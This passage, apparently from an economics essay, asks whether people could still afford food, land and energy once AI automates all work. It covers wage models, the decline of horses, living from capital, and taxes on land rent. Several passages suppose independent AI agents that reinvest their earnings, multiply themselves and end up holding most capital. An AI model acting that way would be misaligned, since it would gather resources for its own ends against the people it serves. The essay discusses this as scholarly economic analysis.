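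Farming would therefore shrink as people lost income, but it would survive as long as enough people could outbid the solar company. It would disappear worldwide only if almost everyone were poor or machines bid far more for land than they do in this example. The people in the story who own robots would presumably keep buying food. Critch and Tsimerman explicitly leave out extinction through falling birth rates, so their story and the slow decline in Korinek and Stiglitz cover different outcomes of the same competition.

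### Whether an economy needs human customers

Many people find these scenarios hard to believe because they think businesses need customers, and nobody could buy what the machines make if nobody had a wage. The writer Martin Ford makes this argument in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013). He says only individuals and governments create final demand, since businesses just buy inputs for making something else. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, and he expects growth to falter once automation takes away most consumers' incomes.

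This is partly a mistake about what counts as final demand. The flour a baker buys is an input to the bread, as Ford says, but national accounts treat a new oven as investment, which is part of final demand. An economy can therefore devote a larger share of its output to ovens, data centers and robots, and a smaller share to consumers.

Ford could reply that nobody buys an oven unless somebody will eventually eat the bread, but this assumes that everyone who makes decisions ultimately wants things for people to consume. The assumption fails if AI systems use their earnings to maintain and multiply themselves, or if a few rich owners want ever more computing power. In the last row of the farm table, 1,600 machines produce 400 tons of output, all of which goes to their upkeep. Output is higher than in any other row, although there are no human customers. In his slides, Korinek describes this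 kind of economy as "well-functioning" and rejects as a fallacy the idea that it needs humans to provide demand.

Machines would also have to be able to buy things. Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2017 that machines already traded securities, placed orders and made payments. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh expect that within a decade, AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight may be at work across the economy. Such agents could buy electricity and land for a company whether or not its customers were people.

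Ford's argument is more convincing for the transition. Many factories and shops serve ordinary households and can't quickly switch to supplying machines. If wages collapsed and the owners of AI saved their gains instead of spending or investing them, sales would fall and factories would stand idle. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that something similar helped cause the Great Depression. In their account, rapid progress in farming reduced the need for farm workers and pushed down food prices, so farm families could buy fewer goods from the cities, and urban workers suffered too. They credit government intervention during the Second World War with ending the slump, because it increased demand and helped workers move to the cities and retrain.

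Such a slump might slow investment in AI, and it would give businesses a reason to support payments to households. But it wouldn't guarantee that people could afford food. Ford himself defines demand as a desire backed by the ability and willingness to pay, and by that definition a hungry person with no money creates no demand for food.

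## The case that people keep earning enough

Even if machines could do every job better than people, they would not necessarily take every job. Many people already earn good wages doing work that someone else could do better, because that person has more valuable things to do.

### Why a better machine may leave work for people

Economists say a worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

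Smith applies the same reasoning to computing power. Suppose a certain amount of it can produce $1,000 of value an hour as an AI doctor or $2,000 as an AI electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in an hour, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient, so the human doctor keeps her job even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

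This argument requires something that limits the number of AI systems without also limiting people. Smith suggests computing power, which AI systems need and people don't. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that something other than energy makes computing power expensive to produce.

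Rock's Law is weak evidence for a lasting limit, because a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing power. In *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024), the blogger Steve Newman added that investors could keep building older types of factory if the newest ones became too expensive, and Smith agreed. Newman also asked why an owner who only wanted more output would spend resources on feeding workers instead of making more AI. Smith replied that this depended on the technology. They agreed that a large part of the population could become destitute if nothing limited AI, nobody shared the wealth and AI fully replaced human skills.

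Energy doesn't meet Smith's condition, because people need it too. He accepts that the owners of AI could bid its price so high that people couldn't afford fuel or even food. In his example, suppose the land and energy that support the doctor for each hour she works could earn $500 running more AI. The owners of the land and energy won't sell to her for less than $500, and she earns at most $200 an hour. She can't afford what she needs to live, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

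Smith published the essay in 2024 and put this problem at the top when he reposted it in 2026. He wrote that the real economic danger is AI using so much land and energy that too little is left for people, and that readers could take the essay as an argument for limiting data centers.

### What a person's work is worth

In Smith's example, engineering takes up all the AI's time. Restrepo explains why this is unlikely to last. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Food and energy production are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may not be. If machines did only the engineering and people did all the medicine, engineering would keep growing while medicine stood still. At some point, another AI doctor would add more value than another AI engineer. So in the long run machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, including work in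 which people have a comparative advantage.

People can still do this work alongside the machines, but the cost of computing now sets their pay:

wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work.

If five appointments with the human doctor are as good as one with the AI doctor, she earns a fifth of what the AI's computing power costs. She earns $160 an hour if the computing power costs $800 an hour, and $10 if it costs $50. Some jobs may stay entirely human because they pay too little to be worth automating, and for those jobs the formula gives an upper limit on wages.

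Smith expects the price of computing power to rise without limit, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for AI. But in Restrepo's basic model, the price settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while the economy continues to expand. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the research and better technology makes each unit of computing power more productive, which would raise wages.

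The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that a person could still earn a good wage even if a robot could do the job for the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He is responding to the common objection that no one would pay a decent wage in that case. He reasons that a kilowatt-hour would then produce a lot of valuable goods, so power companies could charge a lot for it, and the robot would be expensive to run.

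This answer works for wages measured in general goods, but it also means that households pay more for electricity. Suppose a robot uses two kilowatt-hours for each hour of work, and electricity is almost its only cost. A person then earns enough in an eight-hour day to buy about 16 kilowatt-hours, whatever electricity costs. If providing that person's food, heat and water takes 30 kilowatt-hours a day, the wage isn't enough. If the robot becomes twice as efficient, the day's wage buys only eight kilowatt-hours.

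### Whether people could trade among themselves

If machines pushed wages very low, people could perhaps ignore the machines and go on working for each other as before. Restrepo turns this idea into a proof that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level.

Suppose a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly what it produced before AI. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they earned outside it, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages outside must be at least as high as they were before AI. The proof covers only the average wage, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

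This result doesn't hold if land or energy is also scarce because, Restrepo argues, the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for it.

On the farm described earlier, 100 workers on 100 acres harvested 100 tons before the machines came. With 300 machines on the farm, the wage is a quarter of a ton and an acre rents for one ton. Suppose the workers now want to farm without the machines. If they rent all 100 acres, the rent equals their whole harvest. The best they can do is rent 25 acres, harvest 50 tons and pay 25 tons in rent. They keep a quarter of a ton each, the same as they would earn working beside the machines.

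If the workers own the 100 acres, however, they can keep the machines out and share the 100 tons, or let them in and collect 25 tons in wages and 100 tons in rent. The second option leaves them better off than before. Restrepo makes the same point in a footnote, writing that even with scarce land, wages and land income together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of humanity as a whole, but a family that rents its home and owns no farmland has no land income to fall back on.

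Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the losses. The zone would work again if AI made land and energy plentiful enough for their prices to return to their earlier levels.

### Four paths for wages

The wage formula describes where wages end up once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios without any fixed input to see how wages might get there.

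| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year but never run out | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

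In each scenario, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into fewer and fewer tasks, while investment raises them by supplying machines for the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. In the last scenario, automation gets far ahead at first, and wages recover once investment catches up.

Wages can switch from rising to falling very suddenly. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor and needs the tasks in nearly fixed proportions. Wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterward they start to fall. By the time machines can do 91 percent, wages have dropped by about 85 percent.

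How low wages would end up is much less certain. Trammell objects to how Korinek and Suh calculate the final wage. They make machines better substitutes for people while holding another parameter of their equation fixed, and he sees no particular reason to hold it fixed. He says Korinek confirmed this to him. A different choice could give almost any final wage, so the simulated collapse is better evidence that labor can suddenly stop being scarce than that people would become poor.

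Like Korinek and Stiglitz, Trammell finds that wages need not fall if investors can build more of everything, but do fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people and natural resources are scarce enough. He thinks this effect is weak now. But wages can also fall even if land isn't scarce. If factories that need no people improve faster than the tools people use, investors will put their money into the factories, and workers will have fewer tools.

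Some of Barnett's critics reject his starting comparison and say AI is a form of capital, like the power loom and the railroad, and that more capital has generally raised wages. Those machines replaced weavers and wagon drivers too, but they also lowered prices, increased demand and created new industries.

These critics expect AI to spread unevenly, taking over call centers long before medicine, where doctors need a license, mistakes can do serious harm and patients want to talk to a person. Engineers and writers would become managers of AI staff, and many more people would be able to run a company. When AI can run companies too, people would still own them.

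Whether AI needs people to work with matters more than whether we call it capital or labor. A power loom needed somebody to run it, so more looms meant more work for operators, whereas an AI system that runs itself adds to the supply of workers. The critics are probably right that AI will start to run itself at different times in different jobs, which would give people time to adjust. But the last step of their argument has people living on profits, which doesn't support the claim that wages will be enough.

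### Services that only people can give

Some customers will want a human even if a machine does the job better. Professional chess players still earn a living, although computers have been beating them for decades. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society keeps for people, such as priests and judges. In their model, if there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines could do all the work.

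Such jobs wouldn't have to make up much of the economy. Suppose labor receives 60 percent of output today and AI makes the economy 100 times larger. Customers would then need to spend only 0.6 percent of output on human services to match today's total wages. Smith thinks people in a very rich society might pay $300 for a haircut without hesitating.

But those wages might not buy enough land. In the earlier example, a worker could rent 12 acres for a year with a year's wage. If landowners keep the same share of an economy that is 100 times larger, the rent on an acre is also 100 times higher. A worker whose wage hasn't changed can then rent only 0.12 acres, less than the half acre that grew one person's food in that example. To keep up with rents, people would have to earn a steady share of output.

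The preference for humans may also be weaker than it seems. Restrepo asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best medical care because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh suggest that a robot priest could become impossible to tell apart from a human one.

A law could reserve some jobs for people, or slow automation down. Korinek and Suh find that the right pace of automation would keep wages growing exponentially, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have produced. A small part of that output would be enough to support everyone, so this approach would sacrifice far more than is needed to keep people fed.

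### What happened to horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but machines still replaced them. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives the figures for the United States.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | −44% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | −46% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | −57% |

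Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba cites a study from the South in which using tractors instead of mules cut the cost of some operations by up to half.

Horses disappeared because the city land used for their stables and the time of the people who looked after them had more profitable uses once motor vehicles arrived. Their food didn't become too expensive. Smith points out that calories became cheaper over time.

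In 1940, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food equaled only 6 percent of that year's decline in their population. Most of that decline presumably came from owners not replacing animals that died. By 1956, the number slaughtered for animal food equaled 49 percent of the year's decline.

Comparative advantage preserved some work for horses. They lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, where labor was cheap and there was too little land to justify the price of a tractor. But by 1956, about two thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year.

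Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people will fare better than horses did when engines replaced them. Engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything, so horses had no other job to move to. AI's advantage over people varies much more from job to job. If an AI system can replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, a programmer who retrains as an economist becomes 500 times more valuable relative to the AI. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology.

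These differences help people while machines are still much better at some jobs than others, but help much less once machines can do all jobs cheaply, including operating the new technology. Tabarrok himself worries about a future in which robots with roughly human intelligence replace many workers but do little to speed up growth, although he considers this unlikely.

The more lasting differences between people and the horses that tractors replaced are that people can own property and vote. Tabarrok expects people to own the AI systems and to spend much of the income on things that other people make, whereas the people who profited from tractors had little reason to spend the money on horses. People who own nothing would depend on the owners wanting human services, or on support from voters and governments.

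### What the labor market can show so far

The historical record supports the optimists. In an earlier essay, Tabarrok argues that labor's share of output has been stable for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800. He attributes the apparent decline since the 1990s to employers giving workers a larger share of their pay as benefits, such as health insurance. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

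But we would also expect to see strong employment and rising pay before a collapse. In the example with a sudden turn, wages are still rising quickly when machines can do almost 80 percent of tasks. So we can't use today's employment and pay to predict what would happen after AI learned to do most of the rest.

Job losses in occupations that use a lot of AI wouldn't show whether people will keep earning enough. Restrepo describes a gradual transition in which total wages rise throughout, although workers in each occupation go through periods of falling pay as machines take over some of their tasks. Young programmers could struggle to find work during that transition, just as they could if wages collapsed.

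Knowing whether people who lose such jobs find others that pay as well would be more informative. A lasting fall in labor's share of output, together with a rising return on capital, would be more worrying, because both occur in Korinek and Suh's model as labor stops being scarce. Even then, to know whether people could live on their wages, we would have to compare them with the prices of food, housing and energy.

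## The case that people live from property instead of wages

Many retired people already live without wages, and some economists expect everyone else to be able to do so after AGI. In Hanson's growth model, income per person can rise rapidly despite collapsing wages "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital". With his numbers, the average person's income from capital would double about every 19 months. People wouldn't have to own the machines, because they could lend the money to build them and be repaid from what the machines earned.

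Bryan Caplan restated this view in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, after a conversation with Hanson. In this view, wages fall to subsistence for both people and robots, but people also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages. He sums it up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that human ingenuity keeps making resources more plentiful. This is the case in which people own all the land on the farm described earlier.

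Hanson and Caplan describe people as a group. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the argument to ordinary families in *Life after work*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants full automation as soon as possible, and they consider a tenfold increase in GDP a very conservative estimate. Most families already own something, such as a house or a retirement portfolio, and the essay predicts that even small holdings will probably pay for a comfortable retirement.

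The historical precedent offered for this case is child labor, which declined as machines made families rich enough to do without their children's wages. But those children lived on their parents' wages, so this is a better precedent for supporting people who don't work than for living from property.

Barnett and colleagues also compare humanity's future to Qatar, with AI systems in place of the migrants who make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce. Qatari citizens can retire at 50 and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. However, the state pays them these pensions because they are citizens, regardless of what they own. Barnett and colleagues accept that people with negligible capital might "perhaps even starve", but they think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies because they expect welfare programs there to grow.

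### How much property is enough

Suppose the household of four in the earlier table loses its wages and transfers and needs $14,400 a year for the subsistence bundle. Suppose also that its investments earn 25 percent a year in an economy that grows 20 percent a year. That return would be extraordinary today, but in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent in a fully automated economy.

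If the price of the bundle doesn't change, the household can live indefinitely on the return from $57,600 of investments. In a world with $500 trillion of wealth, that is about one nine-billionth of the total. The household spends its entire return, so its wealth stays the same while the economy grows. After ten years, its share of the world's wealth has fallen by more than 80 percent, but it can still buy everything it needs.

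If the price of the bundle rises every year, the household has to reinvest part of its return to keep up:

wealth needed = yearly price of the bundle ÷ (return − yearly rise in that price).

| Yearly rise in the price of the bundle | Wealth needed at a 25% return |
|---|---|
| 0% | $57,600 |
| 10% | $96,000 |
| 20% | $288,000 |
| 24% | $1,440,000 |
| 25% or more | No amount lasts forever |

With $100,000, the household could live on its investments forever if prices rose 10 percent a year, but its money would run out in the eleventh year if they rose 20 percent.

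The whole bundle probably wouldn't become more expensive that quickly, because machines would make much of it cheaper to produce. Suppose land accounts for a quarter of the price, or $3,600 a year, and only this part rises by 20 percent a year. The household then needs $43,200 of investments to pay for everything else and $72,000 to pay for the land, so land accounts for more than 60 percent of the wealth it needs.

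In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson asks why it would matter who owns the robots if every material desire were met. If the bundle cost a tenth as much, a household could live on $5,760 of investments. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that people without enough capital would starve even while prices were falling, unless someone gave them money.

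Returns might also be much lower than 25 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that returns fall as capital accumulates if land or anything else stays scarce. People stop adding capital once the return, after wear and obsolescence, falls to the minimum they require for postponing spending, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, the household would need $288,000 even if prices didn't rise. However, people in the economy Albrecht describes would still earn wages.

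Albrecht also thinks the most advanced AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value every year. A family that rented out a $10,000 server for $3,500 a year would then have to set aside $3,000 to preserve its wealth, leaving only about $500 to spend. Owning a robot may therefore provide much less spendable income than the robot earns.

### Which property protects against expensive land

Suppose several households have no wages, rent their homes and own $200,000 each. Whatever they own pays them 4 percent, or $8,000 a year, at the start. Then one of two things happens:

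- **Land stays cheap.** Dividends grow tenfold, while rents and the price of the bundle stay the same.
- **Land becomes expensive.** Rents grow tenfold and dividends triple. The bundle, a quarter of which pays for land, now costs $46,800 a year.

The table shows each household's yearly income, with what is left after paying for the bundle in parentheses.

| What the household owns | Land stays cheap | Land becomes expensive |
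|---|---|---|
| Shares | $80,000 (+65,600) | $24,000 (−22,800) |
| Farmland, leased to a farmer | $8,000 (−6,400) | $80,000 (+33,200) |
| Savings at a fixed 4% | $8,000 (−6,400) | $8,000 (−38,800) |
| Half shares, half farmland | $44,000 (+29,600) | $52,000 (+5,200) |

Shares protect a household against falling wages, and farmland protects it against rising rents. A tenant with savings falls short in both cases. Higher interest rates would help the tenant a great deal if the bank passed them on, since $200,000 at 25 percent earns $50,000 a year. But a tenant who spent nearly all of that on the bundle would have little left to reinvest if rents kept rising.

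People can also own the things they need and use them directly. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people who keep scarce resources for their own use don't suffer when the price goes up. This is harder with energy, because it gets used up. A tank of heating oil might protect a family for one winter, so lasting protection requires a permanent right to a supply of energy.

For most families, the obvious example of property is a house. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an exceptionally bad investment for an automated economy. It does nothing to help produce computers, robots or energy, and most of its value comes from an aging building or from being close to other people. They note that the price of a median US house could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

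They are asking who would get rich, however. A modest house is much more useful to a family that only wants to avoid being priced out, because it provides shelter however high rents go. The family would still have to buy food, and its property tax might rise with the value of the land. At a rate of 1 percent, the tax on a site worth $40,000 is $400 a year. If the site's value rose to $1 million, the tax would be $10,000, and an owner with little income might have to sell. The sale would raise a lot of money, but the family would then need a home when land was expensive everywhere.

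### Whether ordinary owners keep their share

Trammell and Patel expect wealth to concentrate among the people who are richest when full automation arrives. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital also raised wages, but will be right once machines can replace workers. Almost everything would then eventually go to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

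Small investors are already at a disadvantage because many of the fastest-growing companies are private. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. AI could make it easier to pool small savings and invest them in such firms, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns between small and large investors would disappear entirely.

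If small investors earn lower returns than large ones, a family could lose its subsistence as well as its share of wealth. Suppose large investors earn 30 percent a year and reinvest almost all of it, while small investors earn 25 percent. The economy eventually grows at nearly 30 percent a year, and rents grow at the same rate if landowners' share of output stays constant. A small investor would eventually be unable to pay rent from shares, however many they started with. A family that owned the land it used would avoid this problem.

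The blogger Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects today's owners to lose their share of capital to newcomers. His example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland. Industrialists often started with one factory or mine and a small loan, then reinvested their profits, so they needed little money from outside investors.

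An index fund wouldn't solve this problem, because it buys established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones. Beren calculates that if the original owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. He thinks they probably capture less than half of the new value in practice. If they lost half their share each time, they would have less than 1 percent of the original share left after seven rounds.

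But the aristocrats didn't starve when their share of the economy shrank, and Beren thinks people will probably live much better than today even as their own share shrinks. The aristocrats also owned land when it was becoming less important, and machines might reverse that trend.

Whether wealth goes to newcomers or stays with existing owners depends largely on whether AI systems can own property. In Trammell and Patel's account, future entrepreneurs are machines that people own, so the fortunes they make go to people who are already rich. Beren imagines independent AI agents that keep some of what they earn and reinvest it. Zvi expects such agents to end up with all the capital, even if the law still protects human property, because they would be the best investors. He criticizes Trammell and Patel for assuming that people would remain the main owners and keep making sensible decisions.

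"All the capital" is an overstatement if some people never sell. An AI system can't lawfully take a field from an owner who refuses every offer and can pay the taxes, however fast the system's wealth grows. The danger is greater for people who have to sell, buy or rent.

### Losses that nobody can earn back

Today, a worker who loses their savings can rebuild them from wages. Without wages, even a fairly small loss could be permanent. Suppose the household with $57,600 has to spend $10,000 on an emergency. The remaining $47,600 earns $11,900 a year, which is $2,500 less than the bundle costs. The household sells investments to make up the difference, so it earns less the next year, and within eight years it has nothing left. Losing $10,000 to fraud or a failed investment would have the same result.

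A tax could also leave the household with less wealth than it needs. A 20 percent tax on investment returns would reduce its return from 25 to 20 percent and raise the wealth it needs from $57,600 to $72,000. Albrecht argues that investors would respond by building up less capital until after-tax returns recovered, and that workers would bear the cost through lower wages. The recovery in returns might eventually help the household, but it could run out of money first. The government could also use the tax revenue to support the household.

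Some owners would choose to use up their wealth, for example by selling their land to more patient machines and spending the proceeds. Trammell and Patel write that a family that spent its fortune would find it essentially impossible to rebuild it. They expect more parents to set up trusts that pay their descendants an income but keep them from quickly spending the capital. They also suggest that a legal limit on spending might be needed, which would serve a similar purpose to a ban on selling land to AI systems.

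Inheritance would matter far more than it does now, because young people couldn't save from their wages. Trammell and Patel cite research finding that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. If a couple leaves $50,000 to two children, each inherits $25,000, more than the $14,400 one person needs at a 25 percent return and steady prices. If the couple has four children, each inherits $12,500, which isn't enough. If people lived much longer, their children might also have to wait many decades for the money.

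None of these precautions helps people who have no wealth to protect when wages collapse. About a quarter of Americans currently have none, or owe more than they own.

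## The case that governments would prevent it

People with neither wages nor property would need transfers, which most governments already make. Smith expects that if AI began to use up energy people needed to survive, most governments would limit its use or tax its owners. He thinks societies don't let a few people own everything while everyone else dies, although he mentions that cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

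At today's prices, keeping everyone alive would cost a rich country fairly little. If the average worker earns twenty times the cost of subsistence and labor receives 60 percent of output, one person's subsistence costs 3 percent of output per worker. Supporting one other person per worker brings the total to 6 percent of output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put US taxes at about 25 percent of GDP. If the economy grew tenfold and the cost of subsistence stayed the same, the share of output needed would fall from 6 percent to 0.6 percent. But if the cost of subsistence rose as fast as the economy grew, the share would stay at 6 percent.

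History gives some reason to expect governments to adopt new policies. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments created the welfare state in the late 19th century, modern income taxes in the early 20th and value-added taxes later, each in response to a major economic change. He adds that governments sometimes responded late. A delay of years would be too long for families that can't buy food.

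### Why taxing rent does little harm

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating people for lost wages could be nearly free. Their Observation 4 is that if governments can tax the rents of fixed factors without distorting anyone's decisions, machines that replace workers can leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

Most taxes reduce the supply of whatever is taxed. A tax on wages leads some people to work less, and a tax on machines leads investors to build fewer of them. But a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Landowners can't pass the tax on to their tenants either, because they already charge as much as tenants will pay. The American writer Henry George argued for taxing the unimproved value of land in 1879.

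On the farm described earlier, 300 machines cut the total wages of 100 workers from 50 tons to 25 and raised the landowner's rent from 50 tons to 100. A 25 percent tax on the rent would bring in 25 tons, enough to restore the workers' old incomes. The landowner would keep 75 tons, 50 percent more than before the machines came, and the harvest would stay at 200 tons.

A tax on the machines works less well. Suppose each machine costs a quarter of a ton a year to own and run, which is also what it earns. If the government takes 20 percent of those earnings, owners will get rid of machines until each remaining one earns 0.31 tons before tax, which leaves 156 machines and a harvest of 160 tons. With fewer machines using up the harvest, what remains for people falls only from 125 tons to 121, and the wage rises by a quarter. But the tax raises less than 10 tons.

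Korinek and Lockwood note that governments tax rents much less than economic theory recommends, partly because pure rent is hard to identify and partly because of politics. As AI spreads, they think other things in fixed supply could become worth taxing, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and deposits of rare-earth metals. But a heavy tax on rare-earth deposits might discourage companies from looking for new ones. Korinek and Stiglitz see a similar problem with capital. Taxing the windfall on an existing factory does no harm, but the tax office has to distinguish that factory from a new one that investors might decide not to build because of the tax.

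### A rent tax that pays for food

In the earlier example of solar panels on farmland, an acre of crops feeds two people and costs $200 a year to farm. Suppose a region has 100 acres and 100 people with no other income, so feeding everyone takes 50 acres. A solar company will rent any acre that isn't growing food, and landowners grow food only if it pays them as much as the company does.

The government taxes the rent on all 100 acres, at the same rate whether they hold wheat or solar panels, and gives everyone enough to buy food.

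| Solar company's bid per acre | Price of one person's food | Cost of feeding everyone | Total rent | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
| $2,000 | $1,100 | $110,000 | $200,000 | 55% |
| $10,000 | $5,100 | $510,000 | $1,000,000 | 51% |

Food becomes more than eight times as expensive between the first row and the last, but the necessary tax rate falls, because the rent that makes food expensive also pays for it. As bids rise, the rate falls toward 50 percent, because people need half the land to feed themselves. If they needed 90 percent, the rate would have to be above 90 percent.

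Feeding people isn't always cheap for a rich economy. When land is the scarce input, machines can't use the acres that grow food, so the cost of feeding people includes what machines could have produced on that land.

### Four ways to protect people

A government could also give people a fixed amount of money, give them land they can't sell, or limit how much land AI can use. The next table compares these policies with an indexed income in the same region. Each policy starts when the solar company bids $1,000 an acre, and the bid then rises to $10,000.

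| Policy | Income per person | Price of one person's food | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed income of $600 | $600 | $5,100 | −$4,500 |
| An income indexed to the price of food | $5,100 | $5,100 | $0 |
| Half an acre each, which people can lease but not sell | $5,000 | $5,100 | −$100 |
| A 50-acre limit on solar panels, with no payments | $0 | At least $100 | −$100 or worse |

A **fixed income** raises the left-hand side of the subsistence condition only once, so it becomes inadequate once prices rise far enough. Adjusting it for average inflation might not help, because cheaper phones and furniture could offset, in the average, more expensive food and rent.

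If the government pays people an income indexed to the cost of necessities, it bears the risk of rising prices. It therefore needs revenue that rises with that cost. A tax on rent provides this, unlike a tax on falling wages. The index also has to reflect local prices, or tenants in expensive cities won't receive enough. Korinek notes that technology could lower the income people need to subsist.

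Governments could give people **rights to land that they can't sell**, which Korinek and Stiglitz call a human "reservation". This protects people from rising rents whether they use the land themselves or lease it out. In the table, the remaining $100 is the cost of farming.

A ban on selling protects only people who already own land or energy rights, so the government would have to give some to everyone else. It would also need a supply for children born later. Owners who needed cash might sign a 99-year lease, which is close to a sale. Allowing only short leases would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from raising a large sum for an emergency.

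Limiting AI's resource use would help mainly by keeping prices down, although it could also protect wages if Smith is right about comparative advantage. But people with no money still couldn't pay the $100 it costs to grow their food.

Officials also have to set the right limit on how much land can hold panels. If they allowed panels on 80 acres, the other 20 would feed only 40 people. If they allowed them on 20 acres, 30 acres that nobody needed for food would go without panels, and up to $300,000 a year in rent would be lost.

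Senator Bernie Sanders advocates what Smith calls a "hard cap" on data centers, though Smith might prefer a looser limit. Electricity rules for data centers are a milder way to protect other users.

### What governments could tax

Many governments rely heavily on taxing work, and this would have to change. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise:

maximum labor-tax revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s).

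Here s is labor's share of output and ε measures how much people cut back on work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the tax can raise at most 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, and under 10 percent when labor's share is 10 percent. In a much larger economy, that smaller percentage could still be more money than before, but most of the new income would escape the tax.

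Governments could struggle to fund public services well before AGI. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) studies welfare states that tax capital more lightly than labor. Automation moves income from labor to capital, which makes public services harder to fund even if they stay the same share of the economy.

Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption as long as people remain the main consumers. They estimate that a 37.5 percent tax on consumption could replace all current US tax revenue. But unless the government exempted necessities, the tax would make them more expensive. The household that needs $14,400 a year would then need $19,800, so its transfer would have to rise by $5,400.

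A consumption tax no longer works if AI systems, or a few very rich owners, reinvest almost everything they earn. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to take later. In their basic model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, such as 4 percent a year. In a variant where AI capital would grow 20 percent a year without the tax and people are less willing to wait for their income, the best rate is about 11 percent. The capital and the income people receive from it would still grow about 7 percent a year.

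Economists and others proposed several more specific policies in 2025 and 2026:

- **Taxes on AI use.** *Position* (2026) argues for research on taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and outlines a three-stage audit to enforce such a tax.
- **Public ownership.** *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes proposals for public wealth funds and for taxes that would give the public shares in AI companies. It also mentions windfall clauses, under which companies would share unusually large profits.
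- **Capital for everyone.** Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider "universal basic capital", which would give everyone an ownership stake, and permits for computing power issued by the state. They also consider a basic income that rises with capital income.

These papers discuss them as proposals, not as laws already in force.

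Token taxes have serious practical problems. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports four objections from Dave Friedman. A token is an accounting unit and doesn't measure value or energy. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. A tax on domestic AI companies would favor foreign ones. And the price per token has been falling about 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 tax is 10 percent of their price, but a year later the same tokens would cost 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times their price.

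Growiec and colleagues expect that inequality will fall for long only if policies share out the income from capital such as computers and robots. In their model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of this kind of capital. But the model doesn't include land. If land becomes the scarce resource, Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for taxing land rent is more relevant to whether people can afford food.

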